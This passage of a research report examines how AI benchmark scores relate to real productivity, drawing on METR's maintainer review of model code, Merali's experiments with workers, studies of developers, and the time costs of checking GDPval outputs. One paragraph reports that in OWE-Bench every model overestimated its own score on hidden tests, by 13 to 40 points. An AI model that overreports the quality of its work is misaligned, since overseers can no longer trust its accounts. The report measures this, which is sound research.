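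Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the models' passing changes. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

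On average, the models scored 24 points lower by the maintainers' standard than on the automatic tests. Their scores by the maintainers' standard also rose more slowly, by 9.6 percentage points less per year. That difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, and among models that were the best available when they came out, it shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. METR therefore has strong evidence that the tests overstated how much usable code the models wrote, but only weak evidence that the tests overstated how fast the models improved.

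Acceptance rates can also hide improvement. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the rate hardly moved, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. A comment or two from a maintainer could probably get those problems fixed. METR gave the models no chance to respond to comments, which a human developer would normally have.

### People working with older and newer models

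In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested whether better models make people more productive by giving over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short professional tasks, such as analysing an experiment or evaluating vendor contracts. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of 13 models or no AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15, or $30 if an experienced professional graded the result at least 5 out of 7.

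Random assignment matters because keen and skilled workers often adopt new models first. In ordinary usage data, their skill would look like an effect of the model.

Participants with any of the models earned $1.24 a minute before bonuses and received an average grade of 3.9, compared with $0.69 and 3.3 for those without AI. The time per task fell by about 8% for each year later a model was released, or two minutes on a task that takes 25.

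The saving was 10.7% a year on analysis and writing, and 4.8% on tasks with several steps in other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The 4.8% estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero and may be too uncertain to distinguish from 10.7%, so the experiment is weak evidence that newer models help less with such work. Participants could use the models only through a text chat with limited tools. An agent that operates the spreadsheet itself might save far more time.

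When Merali had the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, the quality grade rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train them, and the best models averaged above 6 out of 7. Participants who used the models averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, so those with the strongest models handed in worse work, on average, than the models produced alone.

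Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough, or edit the model's answer down towards their own standard. If office workers do the same, a benchmark that grades the model alone will show a gain in quality that their employers don't get, although the workers may still finish the work sooner.

This doesn't happen in every kind of work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks. A tenfold increase in a model's training computation made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators.

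### Software developers with and without AI

METR has tried to measure how AI affects people doing their own jobs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers chose 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. When it was, most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

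In one study, developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. They had expected to finish 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed AI had made them 20% faster. Workers' survey estimates of how much time a new model saves them could be wrong by a similar amount.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group.

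| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, later | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new data unreliable, even though the change from +19% to −18% looks like a large improvement. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. The experiment therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true saving could be larger.

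The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. In that time the models changed, but coding agents also became common, and the ten returning developers had months to learn how to use them.

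### What checking costs

By GDPval's calculation, a professional who tries GPT-5 once and checks the result is only 1.12 times as fast as without it. Patwardhan and colleagues also considered a professional who tries up to *n* times before doing the work by hand. The expected time is

(*M* + *R*) × (1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ)/*w* + (1 − *w*)ⁿ × *H*

where, as before, *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *w* the win rate and *H* the time to do the work by hand. The professional reviews a second attempt only if the first fails, a third only if both fail, and so on. With no limit on attempts, the expected time is simply (*M* + *R*)/*w*.

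For GPT-5, *M* is about 4.5 minutes, *R* is 109 minutes, *H* is 404 minutes and *w* is 0.39. The expected time is 360 minutes with one attempt, 333 with two, and 291 with unlimited attempts, which is 1.39 times normal speed.

| Model | Speed without checking | One checked attempt | Unlimited checked attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
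| GPT-5 | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Later models take a few minutes longer to produce their work, so they look worse if the time people spend checking it is left out. They are better when that time is included, because they fail less often and somebody spends nearly two hours reviewing each failed attempt.

For a user who tries GPT-5 once per task, halving the review time would save about 55 minutes per task, as much as raising the win rate by 13.5 points. A release whose work is easier to check could therefore be worth as much as one that wins many more comparisons, but the win rate doesn't measure time saved on review.

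The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If a model fails at some tasks every time, retrying them wastes more reviews than the formula predicts. A professional who explains what went wrong may get a better second attempt, which would reduce the number of reviews needed.

Models can't yet judge their own work accurately enough to take over checking it. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own run and predicted its score on hidden test cases. Every model's predictions were too high on average, by amounts ranging from 13 points (Beam 1.0) to 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon).

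### Isolated tasks and whole jobs

Brand and Burnham expect models that score higher on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index to be more useful, but mainly for isolated tasks. They argue that even near-perfect scores wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession. In all three tests, the tasks are already defined, and the model submits one answer without talking to anyone. It doesn't have to follow a company's policies or fit its work into a wider strategy.

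They expect a change like the one coding agents brought to programming, in which people spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. The size of the benefit then depends on how much of the job consists of tasks that a model can do. If such tasks take up a share *s* of working time, and AI makes them *k* times as fast, the job takes

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

of the original time. Suppose they take up half of a consultant's week. A model that doubles the speed of those tasks cuts the week to 75% of its length, and a new release that doubles it again cuts the week to 62.5%. No later release could get it below 50% without also helping with the other half.

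But a model in a one-shot test also lacks help it would get in an office, where it could ask a question or correct a draft after a colleague's comments. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the scaffolds in these tests kept models from doing their best. A model might therefore be more useful at work than its score suggests, even though it couldn't do the whole job. Testing this would require tasks that last for weeks and involve other people, which are expensive to run and hard to repeat in the same way for the next release.

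### Use in businesses

People use AI models for much less work than the tests suggest is possible. Wan and colleagues estimate that language models could considerably speed up at least half of a worker's tasks in 47% of US occupations. But people rarely used Claude on 79% of the tasks where the study predicts a substantial time saving. Anthropic's January 2026 usage figures, which the study cites, show more than minimal Claude use on only 17.2% of the tasks in O*NET. In software, where adoption is most advanced, METR estimated that Claude Code made about 4% of the changes recorded on the code-hosting site GitHub in February 2026.

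The predicted savings may be too high because they come from a language model simulating a worker, and some people use other companies' models. Still, the gap is wide enough to need an explanation. Apart from limits such as the need for physical work, Wan and colleagues identify privacy rules and companies' proprietary systems as the main obstacles, and a new model that writes better reports wouldn't remove either.

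More output doesn't always mean more value. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 the developers were still getting more done with AI, but time spent on review, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The figures have no comparison group, so other changes at these companies may partly explain the increases.

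The link between test scores and profit is even less direct. A company that finishes its reports sooner earns more only if it sells more of them, cuts its costs or raises its prices. Competitors with the same model may force prices down. The company also has to pay for software, new procedures and staff training before it saves any money.

By the time any benefit shows up in a company's accounts, the model that started it may be several versions old. Anthropic alone had released eight flagship models in 2026 by late September, so a company's annual results could reflect all eight, along with whatever else its staff used. To measure the value of one release, a company could give it to a random half of its teams a month early, while the rest kept the old model, and compare how much accepted work each group finished per hour, including hours spent checking.
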